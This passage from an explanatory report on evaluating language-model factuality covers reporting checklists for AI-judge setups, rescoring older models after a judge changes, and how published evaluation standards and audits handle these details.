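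| The severity rule, with examples and a count for each tier | A developer can choose the most flattering threshold |
| Number of questions, answers and claims | Readers can't tell a real difference from chance |
| Average claims per answer for each model | Shorter answers pass for more accurate ones |
| Results of human checks on both flagged and accepted claims | A judge's consistent bias stays hidden |
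| Older models' rates under the current judge | A stricter or more lenient judge distorts the trend |

The human checks need to cover each model separately, because a judge's errors can differ between models. If the checks use a random sample of claims and the report states the number of questions, readers can also apply the intervals and corrections from the previous section.

All of this fits in a paragraph and a link to the prompts. For model A's medical answers, the paragraph might read:

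> Model A made material or dangerous errors in 1.2% of its claims (12 of 1,000). It answered each of 125 questions once, with an average of eight claims per answer. The judge, whose version and prompt are in the appendix, split the answers into single claims and searched the web from 1 to 3 September. It could not settle 90 claims, which stay in the total but do not count as errors. Two doctors reviewed all 70 flagged claims and a random 200 of the accepted ones, and the appendix lists their verdicts. Under the same judge, last year's model had a rate of 1.9%.

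A developer can publish the prompts and the counts without publishing all the questions, if it worries that others would use them to train models to pass the test. A few sample questions are enough to show what kind they are.

### Rescoring older models

Suppose a developer's old model has a true error rate of 5% and its new model has a true rate of 2.5%. The developer measured the old model at 3.45% with the lenient judge from the earlier illustration, then switched to the strict judge and measured the new model at 6.9%. The published error rate doubled even though the true rate halved. If the developer also scores the old model with the strict judge, the measured rate falls from 8.75% to 6.9%, which correctly shows an improvement but understates its size.

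Developers would be more tempted to switch from the strict judge to the lenient one. With no change to the model, the measured rate would fall from 8.75% to 3.45%, an apparent improvement of 61%.

The cleanest way to rescore an old model is to judge its saved answers again. Generating new answers would mix the effect of the new judge with random variation, and perhaps with updates to the model. The judge also needs the date of each answer, since a correct statement about who holds an office can become wrong after an election. Rescoring 500 answers with SAFE would cost about $245 at the $0.49 per answer that Zhao and colleagues paid.

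Chehbouni and colleagues point out that companies may update or withdraw, without notice, the commercial models that researchers use as judges. Judging the same set of old claims before each new test would reveal many such changes. If the old judge is withdrawn, its results on those claims could also be compared with its replacement's.

### What published standards require

Several recent standards and guides cover parts of this list. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which is about search systems, recommends using the same judge model, prompt and settings for every system in a comparison. It also recommends reporting all three and, ideally, having people check a representative sample. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) also recommends publishing prompts, and refers medical researchers to the TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist.

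The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, gives similar advice to outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends keeping the judge's full logs, checking its verdicts against people's and reporting uncertainty. It also advises using the same graders and scoring criteria when comparing models or points in time. This implies rescoring older models after a change of judge, though the guidance doesn't say so explicitly.

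The US standards institute, NIST, released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft describes its practices as voluntary, and one of its three sections covers analysing and reporting results. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics.

*LLJ Cards* has the most detailed questions about the judge itself. Its 45 questions cover the judge's version, the date of access, the prompts, the calculation of the final score and the plans for maintaining the system. But a developer could answer all of them without stating how many claims an average answer contained or how unsettled claims were handled. The International Network's guidance doesn't call for these details either, or for a rule on how serious an error must be to count. The omissions are understandable because both documents cover judges for many kinds of task, most of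 which don't involve splitting an answer into claims, but a report on a factuality test needs an additional page for this information.

Better standards will achieve little if developers don't follow them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the groups. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' reports contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

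Those settings, such as the maximum length of an answer, mostly concern the model under test, so the audit doesn't measure how often developers describe their judges. The collection also relies on leaderboards and shared data files, so it may miss details that appear only in a system card. Still, in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a gap comes from the model, the test or the judge.
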